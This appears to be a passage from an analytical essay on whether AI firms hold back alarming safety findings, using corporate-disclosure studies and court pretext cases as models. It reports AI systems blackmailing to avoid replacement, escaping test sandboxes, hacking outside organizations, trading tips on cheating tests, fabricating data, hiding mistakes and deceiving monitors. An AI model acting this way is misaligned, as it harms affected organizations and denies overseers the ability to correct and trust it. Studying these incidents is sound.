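The rules on disclosure also seem to matter. In Japan, almost every listed company forecasts its earnings each year because the Tokyo Stock Exchange expects it to, and the law requires a new forecast if expected sales change by 10 percent or expected earnings by 30 percent. Iwasaki, Otomasa and colleagues (2024), in *Do managers really disclose bad news early?*, repeated the share-price test on 18,053 Japanese forecasts from 2009 to 2022 and got the opposite result. Investors reacted less to downward revisions than to upward ones, which the researchers took as a sign that Japanese managers release bad news early. They also doubt some of the American evidence because US companies choose whether to publish forecasts, and if mainly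 the successful ones do, the sample will not represent companies in general.

Share prices would be a poor guide to how alarming an AI safety finding is, because some alarming findings also advertise the model. An AI firm could make the measurement much simpler by supplying the dates when its staff first saw each result, when they confirmed it and when the firm published it. An investigator could then directly compare the delays for alarming and reassuring findings. She would also want to know when the firm fixed any flaw involved, in case it says it was waiting for a repair.

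### Comparing private knowledge with public statements

A company can also publish a finding where few people will read it and tell everyone else something different. Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes studied this at the oil company ExxonMobil in their 2017 paper *Assessing ExxonMobil's Climate Change Communications (1977–2014)*. They classified 187 documents by the position each took on climate change. The documents included internal papers, scientific articles by company staff, and "advertorials", which are paid advertisements written in the style of newspaper editorials.

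About 83 percent of ExxonMobil's peer-reviewed papers and 80 percent of its internal documents acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by humans. Only 12 percent of its advertorials in *The New York Times* did so, and 81 percent expressed doubt. Supran and Oreskes concluded that the company had misled the public.

These percentages don't measure a disclosure gap, because the company had openly published much of the science. A climate researcher could have read it in a journal, while the newspaper's much larger readership got the advertorials. An AI firm could do something similar by reporting a failed test deep in a technical appendix while its chief executive tells an interviewer that the model is safe. Counting published findings would miss this.

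ExxonMobil rejected the study in a 2020 comment in the same journal by Vijay Swarup, an executive at the company. The comment drew on a critique by Kimberly Neuendorf, a content analysis specialist the company had hired, who disputed the reliability of the method and the choice of documents. The company also objected that Exxon and Mobil were separate until they merged in 1999. The earlier advertorials were Mobil's, while much of the research was Exxon's, so the study had partly compared one company's science with another company's advertising.

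This last objection was a good one, since a company can't be accused of contradicting what only its competitor knew. Supran and Oreskes answered it that year with additional documents. They reported that Mobil had also done mainstream climate research before the merger, while running advertorials that challenged the science, and that Exxon had also expressed doubt in public. The merged company continued to express doubt publicly. They said the new evidence strengthened their original conclusion.

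The answer is stronger on the merger than on the choice of documents. Outsiders had only the internal papers that journalists had found or the company had released, and they didn't know how many others existed. The 80 percent figure therefore applies to the available papers and might not hold for all the internal papers. Someone also has to judge each document's position, and it is hard to keep that person from knowing whether the document is an advertisement or a scientific article.

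To make the same comparison at an AI firm, an investigator would need the firm's internal risk assessments, including drafts, with their dates and authors. She would have to match each one to what the firm told the public about the same model at about the same time. If the invented laboratory's staff wrote in March that the old poison filter fails, and the laboratory told customers in April that its safeguards were strong, she could compare the two statements directly. Comparing a memo about last year's model with a press release about this year's would be open to the same objection that ExxonMobil made.

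### Two quarterly reports at Facebook

In August 2021 Facebook published a report on the most-viewed posts, links and pages in the United States between April and June. Critics had accused the company of spreading misinformation and divisive politics, and the report suggested that most of what people saw was fairly harmless.

Two days later, Davey Alba and Ryan Mac reported in *The New York Times* that Facebook had prepared a similar report for January to March and shelved it. Their article, *Facebook, Fearing Public Outcry, Shelved Earlier Report on Popular Posts*, drew on internal emails and a copy of the report. The most viewed link that quarter, with nearly 54 million views, was a news story about a Florida doctor who died after receiving a coronavirus vaccine. Its headline suggested that the vaccine might be to blame, though a medical examiner later said there wasn't enough evidence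 to tell. According to the emails, executives had debated whether the report would cause a public relations problem.

Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company had considered publishing the report earlier but knew how much attention it would get and wanted to make some fixes to the system first. Facebook released the shelved report the day after the *Times* article appeared.

The comparison is useful because the two reports were so alike. Facebook produced them a few months apart, and both listed the same kinds of things, all of which its users had already seen. It is hard to argue that a list of popular links is much more dangerous in one quarter than in the next, and the obvious difference between these two is that one was more embarrassing.

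The shelved report also differed from the published one because it would have been the first in the series, and first editions often need fixing. Stone's explanation and the emails could both be accurate, since a company that expects hostile readers has more reason to check its work. Two reports are far too few to show how often Facebook withheld embarrassing material. This pair came to light because somebody gave it to reporters, who would have been unlikely to write about two unremarkable reports that Facebook published on time.

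An AI firm that publishes a safety report with each model could supply its unreleased drafts along with the published reports in the same series. If it said that a draft needed correcting, it should also list the corrections and when staff made them. If nobody worked on a draft for four months, the firm was probably not holding it back to correct it.

### Why the size of a gap doesn't reveal its cause

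To measure a disclosure gap, an investigator needs to know how many alarming and how many reassuring findings there were, and how many of each the firm withheld. Turner and colleagues had all four numbers because the FDA's list existed before anyone decided what to publish. The share-price studies include only news that eventually came out, and Supran and Oreskes had an unknown fraction of the internal documents. A complete register of findings would be more useful for measuring the gap than a much larger set of leaked documents.

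Turner and colleagues did not know whether companies had failed to submit their disappointing trials or journal editors had rejected them because they preferred exciting results. They add that some trials may have been flawed, but that companies with ample money and staff owe the patients who took part a good public explanation for not publishing.

Finance researchers have come closer to identifying a motive by comparing managers who had more or less to lose. Campbell, who worked on a study of severance pay, says in the University of Georgia's *Why CEOs delay sharing bad news* that managers promised enough severance disclose good and bad news equally promptly. This suggests that many of the others delay bad news because they fear for their jobs. But boards that offer generous severance may differ in other ways, and an average across many managers doesn't show why a particular manager kept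 quiet. At an AI firm, an investigator could ask whether the people who decide what to publish have bonuses that depend on a product launch, though such a bonus would show only that they had a reason to hide bad news.

To learn why a firm withheld something, she needs records of the decision. In Facebook's case, the two reports alone would fit Stone's explanation quite well, but the emails are evidence of worries about publicity. An AI firm could record who proposed withholding each finding, what reason they gave, and whether they already knew the result. The order of events is especially informative. The laboratory's explanation would be much easier to believe if the security team had marked the poison prompts as too dangerous to publish before anyone ran the test than if the word "hazard" first appeared in an email from the press office after the filter failed.

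## Do AI firms hold back alarming findings more than reassuring ones?

No AI firm has let outsiders see a complete list of its safety findings, or its records of who decided to withhold them, so nobody can calculate a real firm's disclosure gap. The other evidence varies in quality. Written rules are the strongest kind, because someone at the firm chose them before knowing which findings they would affect. Testimony is weaker, especially when it is anonymous. Counts of published papers are precise but leave out unpublished findings. The dates of security incidents are hard to dispute, but almost all of these incidents are bad news, so the dates can show that a firm was slow to disclose bad news but not that it would have disclosed good news faster.

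### Rules about criticism and tone

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it. Kelsey Piper, who broke the story in Vox that month, reported that people who signed could not admit to having made the promise. Anyone who refused risked losing company equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said his equity made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

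Under the agreement, a former employee could tell a journalist that OpenAI's safety tests were excellent but not that they were sloppy, even though neither remark would help anyone make a poison. An ordinary confidentiality agreement would have been enough to keep dangerous details secret.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's earned equity, that he hadn't known about the clause, and that he was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents, bearing Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI the power to take back earned equity. Within days OpenAI dropped the promise from its exit papers and released former employees from it, unless the company had made them the same promise.

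The agreement is strong evidence that OpenAI once treated criticism and praise differently, but weaker evidence about safety findings in particular. Many American companies with no safety findings to hide also ask departing staff to promise not to criticize them, though they usually offer extra pay in return instead of threatening to take away pay that people have already earned. The agreement is also little evidence about OpenAI since 2024.

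In December 2020, Reuters reported that Google had added a review for papers on "sensitive topics", requiring researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations staff. Google's best-known instruction came from a senior manager reviewing a paper on recommendation systems, which choose the videos and articles people see. The manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this didn't mean hiding from the real challenges.

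Reuters compared a draft of that paper with the published version. The draft raised concerns that recommendation systems could spread disinformation and polarize people politically, but the published paper said they could promote accurate information and diverse content. Outsiders can rarely make such a comparison. Counting published papers would not have revealed the change, just as it would not reveal that some articles presented failed antidepressant trials favorably.

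That month, Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the company supported work on AI ethics and was improving its review process. The case is old and concerns one manager and one paper, but the draft and the final version show how the instruction changed the paper.

### What staff have said

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, left in 2024 partly because of the company's limits on publishing. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, he wrote that OpenAI's work now got so much scrutiny, from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he cared about. He also considered some limits reasonable and had helped write OpenAI's. Brundage was well placed to know and complained under his own name, but his complaint was about the amount of review and does not show that reassuring papers got through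 more easily.

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025, wrote that much of its safety work goes unpublished and that it should release more. He was defending the company against the idea that it neglected safety, so much of the unpublished work presumably reflected well on the company. If so, OpenAI was leaving good news unpublished too.

The claim that OpenAI selectively withholds bad news comes mostly from anonymous sources. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reports that four people told WIRED in late 2025 that the company had become more guarded about research on the harm AI might do to the economy. They said this had contributed to the departure of at least two members of its economic research team. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team faced a growing tension between rigorous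 analysis and acting as a de facto advocacy arm for OpenAI. Cunningham declined to comment, so his message is known publicly only through anonymous sources.

OpenAI replied that it had hired a chief economist and widened its research to cover AI's uses, benefits and effects on society, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. That doesn't really answer the allegation, since a company can expand its research and still withhold negative results. Gizmodo notes that the team led by the chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, had recently published a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, who is best known for political damage control. Researchers in that position might come to prefer favorable results without anyone ordering them to.

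If OpenAI did hold back forecasts of job losses, it could hardly have cited security, because such forecasts don't help anyone build a weapon or break into a computer. It could have said that they were uncertain, as forecasts usually are, or that they would cause needless alarm.

A former OpenAI policy researcher, speaking anonymously in 2025, said it was much harder to publish a problem without also publishing a solution. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, expressed a similar attitude when he urged the company to act as a responsible leader and take agency for outcomes. Such a policy has a decent motive, because people who learn of a danger want to know what to do about it. But it holds back only alarming findings, since a reassuring finding doesn't need a solution. It also holds back the worst problems longest, because nobody knows how to solve them.

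In April 2025, Google DeepMind researchers told Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris of the Financial Times about restrictions that affected both good and bad news. They said that papers on generative AI which the company considered "strategic" now had to wait six months before publication. Like other trade secrecy, this probably delays more successes than failures. Some also said that the company had grown reluctant to release papers that made its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than competing ones. But one employee said the company had also blocked a paper about flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publishing it might look hostile. A company that cared only about its sales might have wanted to publish that paper. Google DeepMind said that it remained committed to advancing research and that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

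Leaks about unreleased models also include both alarming and flattering claims. According to Daily Sabah, Axios drew on more than two dozen sources for a report about unreleased Anthropic and OpenAI models. The report described systems that gave deceptive explanations to satisfy their human monitors, and a version of Claude that an Anthropic mathematician used to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. A company that generally keeps quiet about unreleased models will keep some alarming facts private without singling them out.

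Much safety work probably goes unpublished for more mundane reasons. Writing up a result properly takes weeks, and a team with another model coming out soon may prefer to spend that time on the next test. Many results also add little to published work. An Anthropic researcher said anonymously in 2025 that staff there were generally free to publish, but that teams weighed how useful a paper would be against the effort of writing it. In principle, these reasons apply equally to reassuring and alarming findings, although a team might more readily make time for a result it was proud of.

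### Counting papers by topic

Even if all these people are right, we don't know how often firms hold back alarming findings. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) approached the question by counting papers. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With the help of an OpenAI model, they identified 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. They also searched the titles and abstracts of all the papers for words associated with risks in everyday use, such as "misinformation", "clinician" and "addictive". They divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions.

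About 4 percent of the companies' papers dealt with these risks, compared with 6 percent of the universities'. The difference was larger for misinformation. Companies published 8 papers on it and universities published 53, although the universities had only a little over twice as many papers in total. Six company papers covered behavioral topics such as flattery and persuasion. Neither group had any on addiction or on people forming relationships with chatbots.

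But the companies published 24 papers on hallucinations and other errors, and the universities published 28. Relative to their total output, the companies wrote about their models' mistakes at about twice the universities' rate. They have a commercial reason to do so, since customers complain about wrong answers and will pay to get fewer of them. Still, this counts against the idea that companies avoid writing about their products' faults.

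These figures describe the topics of papers, so they can't show whether companies withhold alarming findings more than reassuring ones. A paper on misinformation might report the reassuring finding that a company's model is hard to use for propaganda, while a paper on testing might report that the model deceived its testers. Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards, the safety documents that companies release with their models, where many alarming results appear.

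The count also can't distinguish a company that studied chatbot addiction and buried the results from one that never studied it, because both would have published nothing. Only the first would have withheld a finding. The second may have avoided the subject for fear of what it would learn, as Dye's model would predict, or its researchers may have thought something else was more important. Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a philosophy, common at these companies, that puts unlikely catastrophes ahead of everyday harms. A researcher who holds that philosophy might ignore addiction and still publish an alarming paper about AI escaping human control.

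Strauss and colleagues also found some evidence that published AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They cite the Financial Times report that the company might be holding papers back for competitive reasons, and add that it had also taken on the Gemini product. The overall decline doesn't show whether the number of alarming papers fell faster than the rest.

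### How the breaches of 2026 came out

In 2026, several companies learned that their models had got into other organizations' computers or taken over parts of their websites. We can compare the date each company found out with the date the public did.

| Company and target | When it happened | When the company learned | Who told the public first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | Hugging Face, July 16 |
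| OpenAI, German wiki | From May | Weeks before September 4 | Reuters, September 4 |
| OpenAI, Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | By August 12 | Australia's prime minister, September 24 |
| Anthropic, three organizations | From April | Late July | Anthropic, July 30 |
| Google, three companies | May | Late July | The Wall Street Journal, after September 12 |

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, detected and stopped the intrusion itself. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation, who said OpenAI didn't notice what its agents had done until well after that, when the FBI had already been alerted. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, gives July 20 as the date of discovery. The company disclosed its part before the end of July and later let outside researchers review the incident on terms it set. For most of the delay,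 OpenAI wasn't withholding anything, because it didn't yet know what its agents had done.

OpenAI has less of an excuse in the case of the German wiki. For about two months, its agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant programming site that anyone can edit, to trade tips on cheating in their tests. They made more than 15,000 edits. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI web addresses came to the site. The outside researchers who documented the activity took this as a sign that employees had found the agents and shut them down.

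Two of those researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, had found the edits in late August while searching the open web for unauthorized agents. Reuters published their findings on September 4 and reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day.

Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. That denial doesn't rule out pressure from executives outside the legal team. OpenAI also said that the wiki was unrelated to Hugging Face and so didn't belong in a report about Hugging Face. That is reasonable, but the company could have published a separate report.

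In a statement on September 5, OpenAI conceded that its disclosure practices "need to expand" and said the industry had no clear standard for reporting unintended AI behavior. It did not immediately tell Reuters why it had waited until after the story to discuss the "wiki incident", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026).

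The disclosure rules were unclear. Nolan points out that no American law required OpenAI to disclose the incident, but European law might have required a report to regulators. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, observed that the code of practice OpenAI signed in Europe sets deadlines, but not for this kind of event. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but wouldn't say when. OpenAI may therefore have told a regulator well before it told the public.

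US Representative Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague had already written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company had refused to answer. Silence is more suspicious after a direct question, because a company that knew of no similar cases could simply say so. But a company's lawyers may advise it not to answer such letters whatever the truth is, so a refusal is only modest evidence that it had something to hide.

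OpenAI had meanwhile disclosed that its new model, Astra, sometimes tries to evade oversight. *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) describes this as part of a pattern in which OpenAI publishes categories of risk but withholds specific instances. A reader deciding whether to trust Astra might well learn more from the general warning than from an old incident. But the incident would attract much more attention, so a company worried about its image would rather publish the warning.

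### Who was slow over Medicare?

The Medicare case is unusually well documented because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it in November 2026. In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got around blocks on a public statistics portal and retrieved some files that weren't public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the company's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, during a review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, on September 10.

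OpenAI emailed the agency 84 days after the breach, but it may not have known about the breach for up to 55 of those days. It still has to explain the other 29. Altman later said OpenAI's disclosures were slow because it was trying to understand petabytes of logs while working with affected organizations, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*. This could explain why a full public account took time, but OpenAI could have sent a short private warning sooner. It also sent the warning to an inbox meant for tips from the public. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said Altman had admitted that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

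The Australian government was slow as well. Services Australia found the email a day and a half later, rated the breach "low" in impact, and did not tell the prime minister's office until September 19. When Albanese announced the breach on September 24, he complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government (WBOI, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke*, 2026). He had good reason to complain about OpenAI's conduct in August, but by late September at least one official in his own government also wanted the company to stay quiet in public. On September 18, Services Australia's head of cybersecurity wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent.

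### Similar breaches at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic and Google make a better comparison. Both learned in late July that their models had got out of badly configured tests and broken into three real organizations. The security firm Irregular ran Google's tests and had been involved in similar incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

Anthropic found its three cases in a review prompted by the Hugging Face breach and disclosed them on July 30, according to Anadolu Agency. Google said nothing publicly about its breaches until The Wall Street Journal asked about them, and then confirmed them, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. Google had known for at least six weeks by then, because its confirmation came after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on September 12 for AI development to slow down.

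Google said that its model had stopped each time it realized it had reached a real company, so this was not a case of misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google also said the hacks had caused no harm and therefore didn't warrant public disclosure. Google had told the three companies and the federal authorities. Anthropic's cases were somewhat worse, since one of its models had released a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. A company could honestly publish the worse incident and leave out the milder one. But if Google's model did stop of its own accord, that was partly reassuring, and Google had more to gain than Anthropic from explaining it publicly.

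Disclosure was also easier for Anthropic than it would have been in June, because OpenAI had just received the worst publicity and readers would see three more breaches as part of an industry problem. Google was in the same position but kept quiet.

Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* and Engadget both say that Meta disclosed its own breach before Google did, but neither gives dates, so Meta can't be ranked for speed. Engadget also reports that OpenAI's agents broke into RubyGems, a service for sharing software, in May, and that OpenAI revealed this only months later. OpenAI may again have been unaware of the break-in for some of that time, since it was still searching its old logs in September.

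In three of the five cases in the table, the company knew about the incident but an outsider reported it first. In a fourth, the victim spoke about it before the company had noticed. However, these are the best-known cases, and some became well known because the company had kept quiet, so we can't infer from them how often companies disclose a breach promptly.

### Tens of thousands of incidents

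Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on September 26 that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done something that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Her sources said that "many" were not yet public. *Mother Jones* changed "many" to "most" when it retold the story, which may be true but is more than Mills reported.

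The number is less shocking than it sounds. Mills reported that the incidents include unsuccessful attempts to get past guardrails, that most are not known to have caused real harm, and that in some tests the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. AI companies also run hundreds of thousands of tests or more. If a company ran 400,000 and something went wrong in 5 percent of them, it would have 20,000 incidents and 380,000 uneventful runs, and it would publish hardly any of either individually. If we count every run as a finding, the company withholds nearly all its findings, both alarming and reassuring, so its disclosure gap is close to zero.

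It makes more sense to count a whole test as one finding, and by that count some of these incidents are already public. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model tried to escape its sandbox, a sealed-off testing environment, in 1.5 percent of runs of an adversarial test that it could complete only by escaping. That figure covers every attempt in the test without describing any of them. But a rate isn't enough when a model gets into somebody's website, because the owner needs to know about that particular incident.

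Anthropic has commissioned an outside safety organization to examine its models' behavior. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that people want to know AI is being developed safely and that this starts with what the companies do themselves. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models, which would be an expensive response to a problem it saw only as bad publicity. In their replies, neither company said what share of serious incidents it intends to publish.

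### Bad news that companies published themselves

In May 2025, Anthropic published a 120-page system card for Claude Opus 4. One test placed the model in a fictional company, where it learned from emails that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The testers designed the scenario so that the model had to either accept being shut down or manipulate someone. The model frequently threatened to expose the affair.

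Anthropic published alarming test results that it could have withheld, and was criticized for it. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) describes headlines about a model that "resorted to blackmail" and a social media backlash over another test, in which the model reported its users to the authorities. Some people said the results made them distrust the company. Goldman worried that this reaction would lead other companies to disclose less.

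As in the earlier worked example, Anthropic should get credit for publishing an alarming result that was safe to disclose, though perhaps less than usual, because it sells itself as the careful AI company and a frank report supports that image. It also released the model with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models had, so it had something reassuring to announce along with the bad news.

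Goldman contrasts the report with those of Anthropic's competitors. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it wasn't a frontier model and didn't need one, and Google had published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model. A missing system card is evidence of poor disclosure in general, but only weak evidence that a firm holds back alarming findings more than reassuring ones, because the firm has withheld both.

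OpenAI published six reports on September 16, 2026, along with a framework for reporting misalignment. Its models had, among other things, covered up mistakes, made up data and moved files onto the open internet without permission. No American law required the company to admit any of this. But it had promised the framework only after Reuters exposed the wiki incident, so we can't tell whether it would have published the reports without that pressure.

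None of the six was about Medicare, although OpenAI had known about that breach for at least a month and had emailed Services Australia six days earlier. According to Tom's Hardware, cases involving an outside organization go on a "Slow Track", where OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. Other cases have deadlines of six business days if they are ready to disclose and 12 if they need a small investigation, according to news coverage that an Australian official quoted in an email. The slow track protects victims who haven't yet repaired the flaw, but it also means that incidents with victims, which are the most likely to embarrass OpenAI, can take the longest to come out.

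OpenAI has continued to report incidents since then. In late September it disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways, though it didn't consider these breaches. It later revealed that agents had hacked a New South Wales government site in June. *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*, published by The News International, reports that the company was spending over $500,000 a day to search 50 petabytes of records and had notified more than 100 organizations. OpenAI said it would "err on the side of notification". A company determined to hide its failures would be unlikely to spend so much looking for more of them, although governments were also asking it questions by then. The notifications were private, and most of the organizations have not been publicly named.

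### What outsiders can conclude without a full count

Outsiders hear about hidden bad news far more often than hidden good news, even if a company hides both equally. Suppose a company has 100 alarming findings and 100 reassuring ones, and withholds 30 of each. Journalists and victims uncover 10 of the hidden alarming findings. Nobody uncovers any of the hidden reassuring ones, because a test that went well has no victims to report it. The public then knows of 10 hidden alarming findings and no hidden reassuring ones, although the company withheld both at the same rate.

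This objection applies to the breaches of 2026, however many of them come out, but not to cases in which someone treated a statement differently because it was unflattering. OpenAI did that openly in its exit agreement, and Google's reviewer did it to a paper whose draft survives. The anonymous accounts from OpenAI's economists and Google DeepMind's researchers describe more recent cases, with less proof. It is reasonable to conclude from this evidence that both companies have at times held back bad news because it was bad. How often they do so is unknown, and there is too little evidence of this kind about Anthropic or Meta to say whether they do it.

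OpenAI could make the guess much better without publishing a list of all its findings, because its log review should already give it the dates needed to measure delays, including when it told each victim. With those dates and a short description of each case, an outsider could see whether more embarrassing incidents tended to come out later than equally dangerous but less embarrassing ones. The result might embarrass the company. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that developers publish only summaries of sensitive information and give regulators the details, but they concede that this may not fully prevent harm to a developer's reputation.

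## Does the firm apply its stated reasons consistently?

To test for consistency, anyone can compare a firm's stated reason for secrecy with what the firm has published. This doesn't require a complete list of the firm's findings. American judges have long made similar comparisons, because employers and officials who act for a forbidden reason usually give a respectable one instead.

### How courts infer a pretext

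Percy Green, a black mechanic, lost his job at an aircraft manufacturer in St. Louis in 1964. He protested that the company's hiring was racist and took part in a "stall-in", in which activists stopped their cars on the roads to the plant to block the morning shift. When the company advertised for mechanics the next year, Green applied, but it turned him down and gave his part in the protests as its reason.

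In *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court set out the order of proof in a hiring discrimination case. Green first had to show that he belonged to a racial minority, that he was qualified, that the company rejected him, and that it kept looking for people with his qualifications. The company then had to offer a legitimate reason, and Green's part in the stall-in was one. But Green then had the right to try to prove that this reason was a pretext. The justices considered it especially relevant whether the company had kept or rehired white employees whose acts against it were of "comparable seriousness". Lawyers call such employees comparators. Statistics about the company's hiring could also help, though the justices warned that they might not settle why it had rejected one particular man. Likewise, a gap between how often an AI firm publishes good and bad safety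 news can help show a self-serving motive, but it may not settle why the firm withheld a particular result.

When an AI firm withholds a finding as too dangerous, one test of its consistency is whether it has published anything else about as dangerous.

Roger Reeves was 57 and had worked for a toilet seat manufacturer for 40 years when it fired him, saying he had kept poor attendance records. He sued for age discrimination and gave evidence that many of the alleged errors weren't errors. The time clock often failed to read employees' cards, so supervisors checked who was at work and wrote in 7 a.m. by hand. A jury believed him, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because it wanted more evidence that age was the motive.

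In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products, Inc.* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a jury may infer discrimination from an employer's false explanation for its decision, together with the basic facts of the case, partly because the employer is in the best position to give the real reason. The jury doesn't have to draw that inference, because an employer might lie to hide something other than discrimination, in which case the false explanation is little or no evidence of discrimination.

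We should ask whether a firm's stated reason is true and, if it isn't, what else might explain its secrecy. Suppose a laboratory says that the prompts that beat its old poison filter are too dangerous to publish, but a student posted them all on a popular forum months ago. The public should no longer believe that withholding the prompts protects anyone. But that doesn't reveal why the laboratory withheld them. It may have been hiding a dispute with the contractor who built the filter, or it may never have seen the forum.

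In 1987 a Santeria church, whose worship includes animal sacrifice, announced plans to open in Hialeah, Florida. The city council called an emergency meeting and within months had banned ritual sacrifice, saying it wanted to prevent cruelty to animals and protect public health. In *Church of Lukumi Babalu Aye v. City of Hialeah* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court found that these reasons applied equally to many things the city still allowed. People in Hialeah could fish, exterminate rats, and have stray animals put down. Hunters could bring carcasses home and eat the meat without an inspection, and the bans didn't cover restaurants' garbage. The city argued that killing animals for food was self-evidently important, but this did not explain why only religious killing had to stop.

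The justices accepted that all laws are selective to some extent. They based their decision on how large the gaps were and on the burden falling almost entirely on one religion. An AI firm's secrecy policy will also have gaps, so we should ask whether it exempts material that benefits the firm but is as hazardous as what the firm withholds.

The fourth case concerned when a stated reason arose. Wilbur Ross, the US Secretary of Commerce, announced in March 2018 that the next census would ask every household about citizenship. He said the Justice Department had requested this to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act. Documents produced in the lawsuit showed that Ross had started work on the question about a week into the job. His staff had tried to get other offices to request it before they persuaded the Justice Department's civil rights lawyers.

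In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court found that the only reason Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had given for adding a citizenship question to the census seemed "contrived", while a different majority found his decision reasonable on the evidence before him. A decision can therefore be defensible even when the official reason had nothing to do with it. The Court also said that it is not improper for officials to take office with a policy in mind and then look for support, and that they often have unstated reasons as well as stated ones.

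For an AI firm, the question is whether anyone there held the stated reason before the firm decided to keep quiet, and outsiders can rarely answer it. Steptoe's *Supreme Court agrees with Judge Furman that census citizenship question was added* quotes a passage in which the majority wrote that judges are "not required to exhibit a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free", but also that so extensive a record is rare. Ross's critics had a court that could order the government to complete its files, while most people who doubt an AI firm have only its public statements.

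### Turning the questions into a procedure

An outsider can apply most of this reasoning in four steps.

1. Write down the firm's reason in its own words, with the date.
2. Work out what else the firm would have to withhold if it followed that reason everywhere, including material that makes it look good.
3. Search for such material among the things the firm has published.
4. For each exception, ask whether a relevant difference explains it.

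If the hypothetical laboratory never publishes anything that would help poisoners, it must also withhold any sales demonstration in which its chatbot plans a difficult chemical synthesis. Suppose a search of its website finds one, and the laboratory explains that the synthesis was for a harmless dye.

That may be a good explanation, if a poisoner couldn't adapt the steps. But it commits the laboratory to a more precise rule, that chemistry is safe to publish when the substance is harmless. Under this rule, the laboratory could also describe the old filter's failure using a harmless substance. If it refuses, it probably invented the explanation to excuse the demonstration.

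A clever firm can always find some difference between two cases, so each new explanation is worth testing on the next case. Outsiders should also not read too much into a single exception. If the laboratory's rule requires withholding 50 items and its staff have a 5 percent chance of misjudging each one, there is a 92 percent chance that they will publish at least one by mistake. Four such mistakes would be more informative if all four published items flattered the laboratory. If half of the 50 items were flattering and the mistakes were random, that would happen only about 1 time in 18.

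### Information hazards

When a firm says a safety failure is too hazardous to publish, we can check whether it applies the same standard to results about what its models can do. We should compare results with results and details with details. A firm that publishes its model's score on a chemistry exam can consistently withhold the prompts that defeat its safeguards. But if it won't even admit that the safeguards failed, on the ground that the news would attract attackers, then the exam score is a fair comparison, because attackers can also learn from a high score which model is worth their time.

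Unlike an exam score, which shows what a model can do, a safety failure shows that strangers can get the model to do it for them. That difference matters only until the firm repairs the flaw.

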